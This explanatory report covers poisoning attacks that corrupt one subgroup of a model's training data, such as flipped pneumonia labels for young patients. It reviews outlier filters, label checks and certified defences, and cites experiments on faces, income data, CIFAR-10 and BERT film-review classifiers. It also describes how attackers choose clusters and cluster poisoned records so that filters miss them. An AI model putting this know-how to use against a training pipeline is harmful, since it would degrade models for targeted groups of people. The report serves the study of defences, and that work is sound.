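# Detecting poisoned subgroups in training data

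## What a poisoned subgroup is and how training data is checked

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of the examples a machine-learning model learns from. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), dates the first known attack to 2006, when researchers misled a program that wrote signatures for recognising computer worms. That attack made the program perform worse overall. Corruption can also be confined to one group of records, so that the trained model fails for that group and works normally for everyone else. This is hard to detect because most of the usual checks test either single records or the whole dataset.

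Suppose a hospital trains a model to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays. It uses about 18,500 labeled scans, of which about 1,070 (6%) come from patients aged 20 or under. An attacker who can edit the labels but not the scans picks out young patients with pneumonia and changes their labels to "no finding". The attacker hopes the model will learn to treat signs of pneumonia in young patients as healthy, while still reading adult scans correctly. Kulkarni, Chan and colleagues (2024) carried out this attack in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, using a public collection of X-rays that is the source of the numbers above.

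### Records, labels and held-back data

The scans and verdicts form the training data, a list of records. Each record has features (the pixels of an image, or a person's age and job in a table) and a label, which is the answer the model should learn to give. A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes, such as "pneumonia" and "no finding". It computes a probability for each class, and training adjusts its internal numbers, called parameters, to raise the probability of the given label. The loss measures how far the model's probabilities are from that label. Training doesn't check whether the label is correct, so a wrong label affects the parameters in the same way as a right one.

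Developers hold back some records from training. They use the validation set to choose settings and decide when to stop training, and keep the test set for a final measurement. The training, validation and test sets often come from a random split of one collection, so an error that entered the collection before the split ends up in all three. Kulkarni and colleagues flipped labels in the training and validation sets but left the test labels alone, which let them measure the damage. A hospital with a corrupted collection may have no such clean portion. It would need trusted data, meaning records whose labels somebody has verified independently of the training set.

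A subgroup is a set of records that share some feature, such as women over 60 or questions about vaccines. Many papers call this a "subpopulation", and some call it a "slice". Some subgroups are human-interpretable, meaning a short phrase or rule describes them. Others are clusters of similar records that an algorithm finds, and these may have no obvious name.

The simplest way to poison a subgroup is label flipping, which gives a record a wrong label and leaves its features unchanged. *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks* (Paudice, Muñoz-González and Lupu, 2018) treats it as the special case of poisoning in which the attacker controls the labels of some fraction of the training records. The attacker may change existing labels, as in the X-ray case, or add new records with wrong labels, as in *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jagielski, Severi and colleagues,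 2020), which gave subgroup attacks their formal definition. The usual measure of effort for added records is the poisoning rate, α, which is the number of poisoned records divided by the number of honest training records in the attacked subgroup. Fifty poisoned records in a subgroup with 100 honest ones give α = 0.5, but they make up only 0.005% of a collection of a million records.

Target damage is how much an attack raises the model's error rate on the targeted subgroup, and collateral damage is how much it raises the error rate on everyone else. An attacker who wants to stay hidden needs high target damage and almost no collateral damage.

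### What a poisoner may want

| Goal | What the poisoned model gets wrong | Change to the input at the time of use |
|---|---|---|
| General damage | Inputs of every kind | None |
| One chosen input | A single input, or a handful, that the attacker picked in advance | None |
| Backdoor | Any input that carries the attacker's trigger | Someone must add the trigger |
| Subgroup | Inputs from the chosen group, including ones the attacker never saw | None |

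Published taxonomies often have only three of these rows. NIST and the survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) both classify subgroup poisoning as targeted poisoning, alongside attacks on single inputs. Jagielski and colleagues place it in the middle of a scale that runs from attacks on a chosen input, where the subgroup is one record, to general damage, where the subgroup is the whole population.

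Giving subgroup poisoning its own row is useful for detection. NIST notes that general damage usually shows up in the standard performance figures. An attack on one chosen input hardly changes any error rate a developer could measure. Subgroup poisoning produces a measurable error rate in the targeted group, possibly a very high one, but a developer will find it only by measuring that group.

A model with a backdoor has learned to associate a trigger, such as a small patch in the corner of an image or an odd phrase in a text, with a wrong answer. Without the trigger the model behaves normally, so the attacker or an accomplice has to get it into the input when the model is in use. In subgroup poisoning, features that the group already shares act as the trigger. In chest X-rays, for example, the features of a child's chest are visible whichever machine takes the image. The model does not need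 to be given the patient's age, because earlier studies found that models can work out age and sex from the X-ray itself. Once the model has learned to associate a young chest that shows signs of pneumonia with "no finding", it may give the wrong answer for the next sick child, even though nobody has tampered with that child's scan.

Some backdoor defences try to reconstruct the trigger from the trained model, and others screen incoming inputs for signs of one. Neither works against a poisoned subgroup, because there is no trigger and the inputs are unaltered. Defenders can therefore examine only the training data and the model's behaviour on the subgroup.

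### The checks and what they take for granted

Removing or correcting suspicious training records, before or during training, goes by the name of sanitisation. Bi, Pinkerton and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI*, write the general rule in one line. Give every record, with features x and label y, a suspicion score s(x, y), and flag it if

s(x, y) > τ,

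where τ is a threshold that the defender sets. The developer then drops the flagged records or gives them less weight. Methods differ in where the score comes from, and each choice of score carries a guess about what bad data looks like.

Outlier filters rely on the assumption that poisoned records look unusual. They remove records that lie far from the rest, for instance far from the average record with the same label, and the model trains on what remains. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, analysed defenders who filter before training, and also had to assume that outliers among the honest records have little effect on the model. Label flipping makes it less safe to assume that poisoned records look unusual, because the falsely labelled scan is a real patient's scan. An honest record from a rare group may also lie far from the average. Bi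 and colleagues warn that a defence can mistake harmless subgroup differences for an attack, so they recommend counting false alarms within each group.

A label check compares each record's label with the one the rest of the data suggests. One version looks up the most similar records and flags any record that disagrees with the most common label among them. *Defending Against Adversarial Denial-of-Service Data Poisoning Attacks* (2021) describes another version, which trains a classifier on all the data, ranks the records by the probability it assigns to their given labels, and discards the lowest-ranked. Paudice and colleagues relabel suspicious records instead of discarding them. All of these methods require correct labels to outnumber wrong ones among the records being compared. If an attacker relabels most of the sick children, the great majority of labels in the hospital's collection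 are still correct, but most of the labels for sick children are wrong.

Representation-based detectors search for poisoned records using a trained network's representations of them. A representation is the list of numbers that the network computes for an input on the way to its answer, and similar inputs get similar lists. Activation clustering sorts the lists of records that share a label into clusters and looks for a small cluster of poisoned records. Spectral signatures finds the directions in which the lists vary most and scores each record by how far out it lies along them. Both methods depend on the network processing poisoned records differently from honest ones with the same label. Such a difference is natural to expect with a backdoor, where every poisoned record contains the same trigger, but it is less obvious what the difference would be with a flipped label.

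Nearly every developer already measures a model's accuracy on held-back validation records and investigates if it drops. This check works if the damage is large enough to noticeably change the average and the validation labels are correct. For example, if the error rate rises by 30 percentage points in a group that makes up 6% of patients, the overall error rate rises by only 0.06 × 30 = 1.8 percentage points. If someone has flipped the validation labels along with the training labels, even that small rise may not appear, because a model that repeats the false label is scored as correct.

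A subgroup search computes separate error rates for many groups instead of a single average. It can find a damaged group only if the records contain the information needed to define that group and the group has enough records for a reliable estimate, and either condition may not hold. Kulkarni and colleagues needed 17 groups to cover two attributes: two sexes, five age bands and the ten combinations. With ten yes-or-no attributes, each of which a search may require, exclude or ignore, there are 3¹⁰ − 1 = 59,048 possible groups. At the customary 5% threshold, about 2,950 of those could look damaged by chance alone, even if nothing is wrong with the model. Bi and colleagues make the general point that small groups are hard to estimate and easy to discover by chance. But a search limited to broad groups can miss damage, because a model can do equally well for men and women, and for young and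 old, while its errors are concentrated in one combination of sex and age.

A subgroup search also needs trusted labels to count errors against. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) sorts defences by what the defender must already know. Some, including the neighbour comparison, rely on the class labels of the whole training set being correct. Outlier and clustering methods need no verified information. Others compare the data with verified examples, and the methods it lists in this group need from 100 such examples to a fifth of the training set. The cost of verification is roughly proportional to the number of records. For label flipping, at least, a radiologist who rereads a scan can often tell that its label is wrong, but it costs more to find out which of 18,500 scans to reread.

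### Wrong, damaged, deliberate

People who check data for poisoning often try to determine at once whether a record is wrong, whether a subgroup is damaged, and whether the damage was deliberate. Evidence that helps answer one of these questions can be poor evidence for another.

Checking whether a record is wrong means comparing its label with the facts. Outlier filters, label checks and representation-based detectors only flag individual records as suspicious, so someone still has to examine them. To tell whether a subgroup is damaged, reviewers have to measure the trained model's errors on that group against labels they have reason to trust. A few scattered wrong labels may do no noticeable harm, and a model can do badly on a group whose labels are all correct because it saw too few examples or because the disease looks different there. High error in a subgroup is therefore a reason to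 inspect its labels, but it is far from proof that anyone falsified them.

The five checks cannot show whether errors were introduced deliberately, because honest processes can leave the same marks. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, distinguishes poisoning from noise by mechanism. A poisoner chooses which records to corrupt, within a budget, whereas noise arises as the data is generated. He lists human error, ambiguity, faulty annotation pipelines and failing sensors among the sources of noise. These innocent errors are not always spread evenly over the data, and they too can concentrate in one group.

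In a well-documented example from medicine, researchers who build a model to predict a disease often use test results as labels and count every untested patient as negative. If clinicians test one group less often than another at the same level of risk, more of that group's sick members are labeled healthy. Chang, Sjoding and Wiens (2022), in *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting*, call the lower testing rate undertesting and cite lower rates of colon cancer screening for Black patients and biased cardiac evaluation of women as examples. The result resembles the X-ray attack, with false "healthy" labels concentrated in one part of the population, but no attacker is involved. Whether records are wrong and whether a subgroup is damaged are also separate questions. Chang and colleagues prove that undertesting creates no performance gap when the two groups have the same distribution of features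 and the same relation between features and disease, because a model then cannot treat them differently. Gaps can open if the groups differ in either respect.

Radiology labels also contain many unintentional errors. Kulkarni and colleagues name clinical bias, disagreement between physicians and automatic labelling tools as sources, and expect deliberate flips to be hard to spot among these errors. To tell the two apart, an investigator has to look outside the data set, at access logs, older copies of the labels and the original reports. NIST includes access controls and provenance records among the protections against targeted poisoning. A hospital with such records might discover that a few hundred entries changed from "pneumonia" to "no finding" on a single night. But if clinicians never ordered the test, there is no earlier, correct entry to find.

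## Outlier filters tested on spam and film reviews

When no earlier copy of the labels survives, a defender can check only the data itself, and the simplest way is with an outlier filter. How well the filter works against false labels depends on how it measures distance and where the falsely labeled examples are.

### A filter in one dimension

Suppose each record has a single numeric feature. Honest records average 0 in class A and 4 in class B, and both classes have a standard deviation of 1. The filter drops every record that lies more than 1.96 from the centre of the class named on its label. In a normal distribution, 95% of values lie within that distance of the mean, so the filter removes 5% of the honest records.

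An attacker now relabels some A records as B. The filter drops a relabelled record at −1, which lies 5 away from B's centre, but keeps one at 2.2, which lies only 1.8 away. It would have dropped the record at 2.2 under its correct label, because that record lies 2.2 from A's centre, so the false label makes it look more ordinary. The filter also drops a rare but correctly labelled B record at 6.2, because it lies 2.2 from B's centre.

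This filter catches 98% of labels flipped at random, because B's accepted range begins at 2.04 and only about 2% of class A lies above that point. But if the flips all fall in a subgroup of A whose records lie between 2.1 and 2.5, the filter catches none.

In the example so far, the defender knows the true centres, but a real filter usually has to compute them from the data it is meant to clean. If class B has 100 honest records and 30 A records at 2.2 are falsely labelled B, the average of everything labelled B falls from 4 to about 3.6, and the accepted range shifts from 2.04–5.96 to roughly 1.6–5.5. The filter then accepts more false B records and, at the upper end, drops about 6% of the honest ones instead of 2.5%.

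### Five ways to score a record

Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, tested five filters that differ only in the score. The first is the filter from the example, extended to many features. Its score is

s(x, y) = ‖x − μ_y‖,

the straight-line distance from the record's features x to μ_y, the average of all records with label y. Every feature counts equally, which becomes a handicap when most features are irrelevant. With 10,000 irrelevant features that each have a standard deviation of 1, an honest record typically lies about √10,000 = 100 from its centre. A false label that adds a displacement of 4 along one relevant feature raises this to √10,016, or about 100.08. Honest records differ from one another by much more than that.

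The slab filter avoids the problem by measuring along one line only, the line that joins the two class centres. Its score is

s(x, y) = |(μ₊ − μ₋) · (x − μ_y)|,

where μ₊ and μ₋ are the two centres. The formula takes the gap between the record and its class centre, keeps the part that runs from one class towards the other and ignores everything else. A displacement of 4 along that line now stands out however many irrelevant features there are.

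A third filter trains a model on all the data, including the poison, and discards the records with the highest loss. The label check described earlier similarly discards the records with the least probable labels. Koh and colleagues consider this filter similar to the slab filter when the model is linear, except that training determines the direction along which records are compared. Some defenders repeat the training and discarding several times.

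The projection filter is based on the assumption that honest data varies mainly in a few directions. It finds those directions, rebuilds each record from them alone and scores the record by how much the rebuilt version differs from the original. An email full of words that rarely occur together would get a high score. The nearest-neighbour filter scores a record by its distance to the fifth-closest record in the data, so isolated records get high scores.

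Neither of these last two formulas contains the label, which at most decides which class's threshold applies. If somebody flips the label of an honest record, its projection error and its distance to its neighbours stay the same. Both filters can find strange inputs, but they have almost nothing to go on when the input is a real email or a real patient's scan and only the label is false. (Letting the neighbours vote on the label is a different method.)

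### What the 2017 guarantee requires

Testing a filter against known attacks leaves open the possibility that a cleverer attack would succeed. Steinhardt and colleagues therefore looked for a certificate, meaning an upper limit on the harm from every attack of a given size. Their defender combines the distance filter, which they call the sphere defence, with the slab filter, and then trains a linear classifier on the records that remain. The attacker may add ε poisoned records for every honest one, so ε = 0.03 means 3% poison. (Unlike the poisoning rate α, this share refers to the whole training set.)

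The argument rests on the fact that any poisoned record which survives the filter must lie within the filter's limits. For a model with parameters θ, define

U(θ) = average loss on the honest records + ε × the largest loss of any record the filter would accept.

No permitted set of poisoned records can push the total loss of the model θ, per honest record, above U(θ). Training picks the model with the lowest total loss, so the trained model's total loss is no higher than θ's. Because losses are never negative, its loss on the honest records alone is at most that total. So if the defender can find a θ with a small U(θ), the trained model will have a small loss on the honest records under every attack of that size.

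The certificate's limit on loss applies to new inputs only if several conditions hold. Loss on the clean training records must be close to loss on fresh ones, and the filter must not remove clean records that matter much to the model. The loss must also be convex, which roughly means that training cannot get stuck in a poor solution. Linear classifiers can meet this condition, but neural networks generally do not. Computing the limit also requires clean data, which a defender under attack does not have. Steinhardt and colleagues therefore offer the certificate as a tool for judging defences at the design stage.

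In the first tests, the filter used the true class centres, which no real defender would know. On MNIST-1-7 (handwritten ones and sevens) and Dogfish (photographs of dogs and fish), the error rate stayed at or below 4% under every attack tested, even with 30% poison. The certified ceilings were 7% and 10% respectively. On IMDB, a collection of film reviews to be sorted as positive or negative, 3% poison raised the error rate from 12% to 23%, even though the filter used the true centres. The researchers attribute the difference to the many irrelevant words in the reviews, which give poison more room inside the filter's limits without moving the two classes further apart.

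The filter was much weaker when it had to estimate the centres from the poisoned data. With 30% poison, the error rate reached 40% on MNIST-1-7 and 22% on Dogfish, because the poison had moved the centres and turned the slab. Both datasets remained safe with 5% poison or less.

Even a valid certificate of this kind gives a subgroup little protection, because a model with an overall error rate of at most 7% could still be wrong about every member of a subgroup that makes up 6% of the data.

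### Poison that sits close together

In their 2018 experiments, Koh and colleagues tested whether an attacker who planned for the filters could get past all five. They used the same four datasets and a linear support vector machine, a classifier that separates two classes with a flat boundary. They estimated each filter's limits from the combined honest and poisoned data and removed 5% of each class. They ran the filters one at a time and judged each attack by its result against the filter that limited it most.

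Adding 3% poisoned data raised the error rate from 3% to 24% on Enron, a collection of spam and legitimate emails (about 124 poisoned emails added to 4,137 clean ones), and from 12% to 29% on IMDB film reviews. Koh and colleagues give the same error rates in the 2022 journal version. They tried three attacks on Enron, and even the weakest raised the error rate above 18%.

| Data | Honest training records | Features per record | Error without poison | Error when the filter has the true centres | Error when the filter estimates its limits from poisoned data |
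|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-1-7 | 13,007 | 784 | 1% | At most 4% (30% poison) | Little change (3% poison), 40% (30% poison) |
| Dogfish | 1,800 | 2,048 | 1% | At most 4% (30% poison) | 8% (3% poison), 22% (30% poison) |
| Enron | 4,137 | 5,166 | 3% | – | 24% (3% poison) |
| IMDB | 25,000 | 89,527 | 12% | 23% (3% poison) | 29% (3% poison) |

*Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses* (2020), which covers models that predict a number instead of a class, rejects the sphere and slab filters as not viable because of the IMDB result. That seems too harsh. On the handwritten digits, where the classes lie far apart, 3% poison had almost no effect. Koh and colleagues also found the distance filter essential even on the data where their attacks succeeded, because without a limit on distance an attacker could change the model arbitrarily.

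The attacks worked largely because the poisoned records lay close together. The nearest-neighbour filter drops a single odd email because its fifth-nearest neighbour is far away. If there are six nearly identical odd emails, each has five close neighbours, so the filter keeps them. A group of consistent records can also influence training enough for the model to fit them, which lowers their loss and gets them past the loss filter. It can mislead the projection filter by influencing which directions count as the main ones. The distance and slab filters are harder to mislead with a small group, because a few records barely move a class average, so the poison had to stay within the range those filters accept.

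Koh and colleagues conclude that outlier detectors suit anomalies that arise independently, such as random noise, and that a sound defence must allow for coordinated records. This matters for subgroups even without coordination. Where the features that members share make their records similar, mislabelled records confined to the subgroup will lie close together.

The Enron and IMDB figures come from attacks meant to cause general damage, not to poison a subgroup. A spam filter that suddenly got 24% of emails wrong would fail a routine accuracy check. The attacker also had unusual advantages, including knowledge of the honest training data, the training procedure and the test set. The results therefore show how badly filters can fail against a well-informed attacker, and a typical attack may do less damage.

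Plain label flipping was much less effective. Koh and colleagues found that it raised the Enron error rate by only about 2 percentage points, and Steinhardt and colleagues had also found it too weak to do much general damage against their filters. Neither result rules out serious harm to a small group, since an overall rise of 2 percentage points could be a rise of 50 points for 4% of the emails.

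### Newer tests and the cost of false alarms

Outlier detection has had mixed results against other kinds of poisoning. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (2025) tested it on CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions, using web data that contained backdoored examples. Most of these were easy to separate from clean ones. Removing the 10% of records that stood out most from those around them and retraining on the rest cut the backdoor's success rate below 1% in all but two cases, with little effect on normal performance. But in *CatBack* (2025), which used tabular data, the common detector Isolation Forest caught none of the backdoored records, and a second detector did hardly better.

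Both tests used triggers, so they are weak evidence about subgroups with false labels. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, study attacks on single chosen inputs, which they say do not show up in the overall distribution of the data. They recommend that defenders work out in advance which inputs are easiest to poison and protect those. This might also help with subgroups, although their experiments concern individual inputs.

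Defences designed for false labels can have a related weakness. *Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks* (2025) points out that an early correction for label poisoning assumes every label is equally likely to be flipped, independently of the others, which is not guaranteed in practice. Subgroup poisoning violates this assumption because the attacker may flip most labels in one group and none elsewhere.

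Filters also discard clean records, which Han and colleagues describe as a general tendency of methods that use no verified information. A filter with a fixed quota does this by design. In the Enron test, dropping 5% of 4,261 emails removes about 213, of which at most 124 can be poisoned. The proportion is far worse when the poisoned subgroup is small and the collection is large. If 50 of a million records are poisoned, a 5% filter flags 50,000, so even if it catches all 50, only one flagged record in a thousand is poisoned. A developer may be willing to lose the other 49,950, but nobody could tell from the flagged records that an attack had taken place or whom it targeted.

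Those losses may also be uneven. Suppose that scans of patients aged 20 or under make up 6% of a class and lie far from the adult average. A filter that drops the most distant 5% of the class could remove five-sixths of the young patients' scans and none of the adults'. The model would then have very few examples to learn what disease looks like in young patients, even if every label had been correct.

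## Subgroup attacks on face, income, image and review data

Koh and colleagues attacked spam filters and film-review classifiers, aiming to damage the whole model, and found that plain label flipping achieved little. Jagielski and colleagues found that it did far more harm when aimed at one small subgroup at a time. In their most striking case, adding 126 falsely labelled images to a training set of 25,000 raised a classifier's error rate on one subgroup by 74 percentage points and barely changed its accuracy on other images.

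### A filter function and two measures of damage

Formally, a subgroup attack consists of a set of poisoned records, D_p, and a filter function, F. The attacker adds D_p to the clean training data, D. F(x) = 1 if a record with features x belongs to the subgroup, and F(x) = 0 if not. Because F depends only on features, it also applies to inputs the model receives after training.

Let f be the model that results from training on D alone, and f_p the model that results from training on D and D_p together. Then

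target damage = P(f_p(x) ≠ y | F(x) = 1) − P(f(x) ≠ y | F(x) = 1)

collateral damage = P(f_p(x) ≠ y | F(x) = 0) − P(f(x) ≠ y | F(x) = 0).

Each line shows the error rate with poison minus the error rate without it. If accuracy in a subgroup falls from 91.4% to 76.7%, its error rate rises from 8.6% to 23.3%, so the target damage is 14.7 percentage points. Predicting any wrong class counts as an error.

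Jagielski and colleagues estimate both quantities on test records not used in training, so an attack scores well only if it harms new members of the subgroup. Earlier researchers had attacked a hand-picked set of green cars in an image dataset without checking whether the model also failed on other green cars.

Both formulas need f, the model trained without poison, which a developer under attack does not have. The developer can measure an error rate of 23.3% in a subgroup, but has no direct way to learn that it would have been 8.6% without the poison.

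### What the attacker knows

The attacker can add training records but cannot change or delete existing ones, and cannot alter the inputs the finished model receives. This would fit someone who posts material online and waits for a developer to collect it. The attacker does not know the clean training records or the model's parameters, but has separate data from the same source, called auxiliary data, and enough computing power to train a similar model on it.

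The experiments make fairly generous assumptions about the attacker's data. Jagielski and colleagues split each image, face and review collection at random, giving the attacker as much data as the developer (25,000 images each for CIFAR-10, for instance). Real attackers will rarely have data that matches the developer's so closely.

The paper calls this attacker "black-box", meaning that the attacker doesn't know the model's internals. Severi and Oprea, who co-wrote the paper, later called the setting "gray-box" in their lecture notes *Poisoning attacks* (2021), because in most of the experiments the attacker knows the architecture (the general design of the developer's network) and uses it to find subgroups. When the attacker used a different architecture to find subgroups in CIFAR-10, average target damage over the five worst-hit subgroups was about 16 points, compared with 62 when the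 architectures matched.

### Two ways to choose a subgroup

FeatureMatch selects records by annotations such as race, age or education. UCI Adult is a table of about 49,000 people, and the model predicts whether each earns more than $50,000 a year. Its subgroups were combinations of education, race and gender. UTKFace is a collection of face photographs, and the model predicts gender. Its subgroups were combinations of five racial categories and four age bands. People can readily interpret these subgroups, and a developer with the same annotations could list them all. The face model received only pixels, so the annotations were used to choose the subgroup and measure the damage.

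ClusterMatch needs no annotations. The attacker trains a network on the auxiliary data, computes each record's representation and compresses it to a few numbers. The k-means clustering algorithm then groups the records by assigning each to the nearest of a fixed number of centres (100 in the main experiments). The filter function returns 1 for any record whose nearest centre is that of the chosen cluster.

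The attack does more damage when the clusters are built from a better representation of the data. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, Jagielski and colleagues built clusters from the raw pixels and from successive layers of a small network. Damage to the five worst-hit clusters averaged 18.7 points when the clusters came from pixels and 32.7 points when they came from the last layer. Using 50, 200 or 400 clusters instead of 100 made little difference to the damage. However, an attack on a very large cluster is easier to notice in the overall accuracy, and an attack on a very small one affects fewer people or images.

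*Fragile Giants* (2024), a later work on how susceptible models are to these attacks, keeps both ways of choosing a subgroup.

### Label flipping at rate α

In label flipping, the attacker chooses a subgroup with m honest training records, takes αm records from the same subgroup in the auxiliary data, gives them all the same wrong label, and adds them to the training data. At α = 0.5, honest labels outnumber false ones by two to one, and at α = 2 the ratio is reversed.

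Because the features are genuine, a detector can rely only on mismatches between features and labels, and on their concentration in one part of the data.

Collateral damage stays low if the model can treat the subgroup separately. A drawing in the 2019 workshop version by Jagielski and colleagues shows why the model may be unable to do this. When a subgroup sits in the middle of a class, a classifier with a straight boundary cannot misclassify it without also misclassifying many of its neighbours. If the subgroup is at the edge of the class, a small shift of the boundary is enough to misclassify it.

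On a small face model, altering the pixels of the poisoned photographs as well as flipping their labels raised average damage over ten subgroups from 8.4 to 38.6 points at α = 1. This method was too slow to run on the large model, and a faster one did not increase the damage there. Altered photographs might also be easier for an outlier filter to detect, because they are no longer genuine.

### Damage in small and large models

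Jagielski and colleagues tested small and large models on three of the four datasets. For faces, they used a pretrained image network, retraining only the last layer, about 8,000 parameters, for the small model and all 134 million parameters for the large one. For the IMDB film reviews, they used BERT, Google's pretrained language model, retraining the last block and a final classifier for the small version and every block for the large one. For CIFAR-10, they compared a small network trained from scratch with the large image network. For the income data, they tested only a small network, with one hidden layer of ten units.

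The table gives results for clusters at α = 1. Damage is in percentage points, and collateral damage is the average over the attacks on the five worst-hit clusters.

| Data | Accuracy without poison | Target damage, worst cluster | Average, worst five | Average, worst ten | Collateral damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Small models** | | | | | |
| UCI Adult | 83.7% | 37.5 | 34.3 | 24.0 | 1.4 |
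| UTKFace | 84.6% | 22.2 | 13.2 | 12.8 | 0.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 80.3% | 34.8 | 32.7 | 29.7 | 1.4 |
| IMDB | 88.9% | 4.9 | 2.9 | 1.8 | −0.3 |
| **Large models** | | | | | |
| UTKFace | 96.3% | 50.0 | 38.5 | 32.9 | 2.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.3% | 73.8 | 61.6 | 51.8 | 1.3 |
| IMDB | 91.3% | 20.4 | 12.9 | 8.0 | 0.5 |

Poisoning harmed the large models more in all three comparisons, although they were more accurate without it. Jagielski and colleagues suggest that larger models may learn boundaries more specific to each subgroup. Later studies of model size have examined this possibility.

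A small number of poisoned records was enough to damage a subgroup. In the large face model, the five worst-hit clusters had an average of 38 poisoned photographs each, compared with 7,000 honest ones in the whole training set. With 19 poisoned photographs (α = 0.5), the average damage was still 24.4 points. A subgroup can therefore be considerably harmed even when most of its labels are correct.

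The attack needed more poison on film reviews. It had little effect on the small review model at α = 1, and at α = 2 average damage over the worst five clusters was only 6.1 points. In the large model that average reached 30.3 points, with 50.6 in the worst cluster, and collateral damage never exceeded 1 point.

Adding more poison did not always increase the damage. In the large CIFAR-10 model, average damage over the worst five clusters rose only from 61.6 to 62.7 points between α = 1 and α = 2. In the income data, the average over the worst ten fell from 24.0 to 22.4. Jagielski and colleagues attribute such reversals to the irregular way neural networks train. Even at α = 2, no subgroup fell to 0% accuracy, although a model that followed the most common label in the subgroup would have been wrong every time.

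### How far to trust the headline figures

The 74-point result is for the worst-hit of 100 clusters. The average over the worst ten is 52 points, which is still severe, but a typical cluster would have been damaged less. For the large review model, the figure falls proportionally more, from 20 points in the worst cluster to 8 across the worst ten. The researchers also attacked only a sample of the review clusters, because each run took so long.

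Picking out the worst-hit cluster after seeing the results also tends to exaggerate the damage. Errors in a small subgroup vary from one training run to the next, so the cluster with the highest measured damage probably ranks first partly by chance. The worst-hit face cluster in the large model had about 29 training photographs, so the test set probably contained about 25, and one extra mistake would add 4 percentage points to its error rate. The CIFAR-10 result is firmer, because a cluster with 126 training images should have about 50 in the test set, and chance alone would not produce about 37 additional errors.

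An attacker can't be sure in advance which subgroup will be hit worst, although trial attacks on the auxiliary data would give some idea. *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks* (2023) found that the difficulty of attack varies most between subgroups when the model's accuracy without poison is high.

The small review model did slightly better outside the attacked clusters after poisoning, which suggests that some of the collateral differences are ordinary variation between training runs. At the other extreme, the face model's error rate on people outside the attacked subgroup rose by 2.9 points, from 3.7% to roughly 6.6%. A developer who knew what accuracy to expect would probably investigate an increase that large.

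In the CIFAR-10 attack, most of the fall in overall accuracy would come from outside the subgroup. The subgroup makes up about 0.5% of the data, so a 73.8-point drop in its accuracy lowers overall accuracy by less than 0.4 points. Collateral damage of 1.3 points across the other 99.5% lowers it by about 1.3 points. Someone checking overall validation accuracy might therefore notice a slight problem, but couldn't tell from that figure where the damage was concentrated.

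### Clusters compared with annotated subgroups

Attacks that matched on annotations also seriously damaged accuracy for some subgroups. At α = 2, the income model's accuracy for Black women who were high-school graduates fell from 91.4% to 76.7%. The most vulnerable subgroup in the face data was people over 60 in the category that included Latino and Middle Eastern people, for whom accuracy fell from 100% to 60%. Accuracy for White people aged 30 to 45 fell by 15.2 points. In the 2019 tests on income data, Jagielski and colleagues found that collateral damage, averaged over the worst one, three or six annotated subgroups, never exceeded 1.4 points.

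The attacks usually did more damage to clusters. The next table compares the two methods on the small models, listing target damage in percentage points at α = 0.5, 1 and 2, in that order.

| Data | Subgroups | Worst one | Average, worst five | Average, worst ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCI Adult | Annotated | 31.1, 46.7, 25.0 | 14.3, 21.0, 19.5 | 10.3, 14.8, 16.0 |
| UCI Adult | Clusters | 33.3, 37.5, 66.7 | 19.1, 34.3, 36.7 | 12.1, 24.0, 22.4 |
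| UTKFace | Annotated | 40.0, 40.0, 40.0 | 9.4, 14.0, 19.2 | 5.4, 8.6, 14.4 |
| UTKFace | Clusters | 22.2, 22.2, 55.6 | 9.4, 13.2, 33.5 | 7.3, 12.8, 29.4 |

Jagielski and colleagues describe clusters as "nearly always more effective". In the table, clusters are more effective in 13 of 18 comparisons and tie in one. All the exceptions are at the two lower poisoning rates, and none is in the averages over ten.

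Those averages are biased towards clusters because the worst ten were chosen from pools of different sizes. Five racial categories and four age bands make at most 20 annotated subgroups of faces, so the worst ten are at least half of them, whereas the worst ten clusters come from a pool of up to 100. The 2019 experiment is a fairer comparison because, after excluding very small and very large subgroups, it had 31 clusters and 35 annotated subgroups of the income data. Clusters still suffered much more damage, averaging 42.7 points over the worst six at α = 1, compared with 16.9 for annotated subgroups. In one cluster, 78 poisoned records reduced accuracy from 100% to under 8%. Collateral damage was also slightly higher for clusters, at up to about 3 points.

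The likely explanation is that a cluster's members lie close together in the network's representation, so a change that makes the model wrong about some of them makes it wrong about most. People who share a race and an age band may be scattered across the representation, many far from any poisoned record.

A test with Witches' Brew, an existing attack on individually chosen inputs, supports this explanation. Jagielski and colleagues varied only the attack's targets, which were 30 images of one CIFAR-10 class. When they picked the images at random, the attack succeeded on 7.2% of them on average over 24 trials, compared with 13.4% when all 30 came from one cluster.

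Damage can be hard for a developer to find because clusters may not match any group on a list. Jagielski and colleagues describe the face clusters as "not perfectly human-interpretable". One contained mainly older white men. Another contained mostly men with beards or darker skin, and possibly some white men photographed in poor light.

Error rates by race, gender and age would understate the damage to such a cluster. Suppose it has 40 members in the test set and poisoning makes the model wrong about 20 more of them. If 30 of the 40 are among the test set's 300 white men over 60, about 15 of the extra errors fall in that category. Its error rate rises by only 5 points, compared with 50 in the cluster. A developer with trusted labels could instead measure the error in clusters built from the network's representation, which is always available to whoever trained the network.

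## Four defences tested against the subgroup attacks

Measuring errors cluster by cluster requires trusted labels, and the developer can do it only after training. Removing the poison automatically, with a defence that needs no verified data, would take less work. Jagielski and colleagues tested four such defences against their own attacks. TRIM and SEVER, developed to prevent general damage, often reduced the damage to a subgroup, but not reliably. Activation clustering and spectral signatures, developed to find backdoors, barely changed that damage.

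### TRIM and SEVER

TRIM applies the loss filter described earlier over several rounds. The defender has n training records and must supply m, the number they expect to be poisoned.

1. Train a model on all n records.
2. Compute the loss of every record and keep the n − m records with the lowest loss.
3. Train a new model on the kept records, then compute the loss of all n records again. A record dropped earlier can return at this point.
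4. Stop when the kept set no longer changes, or after a fixed number of rounds.

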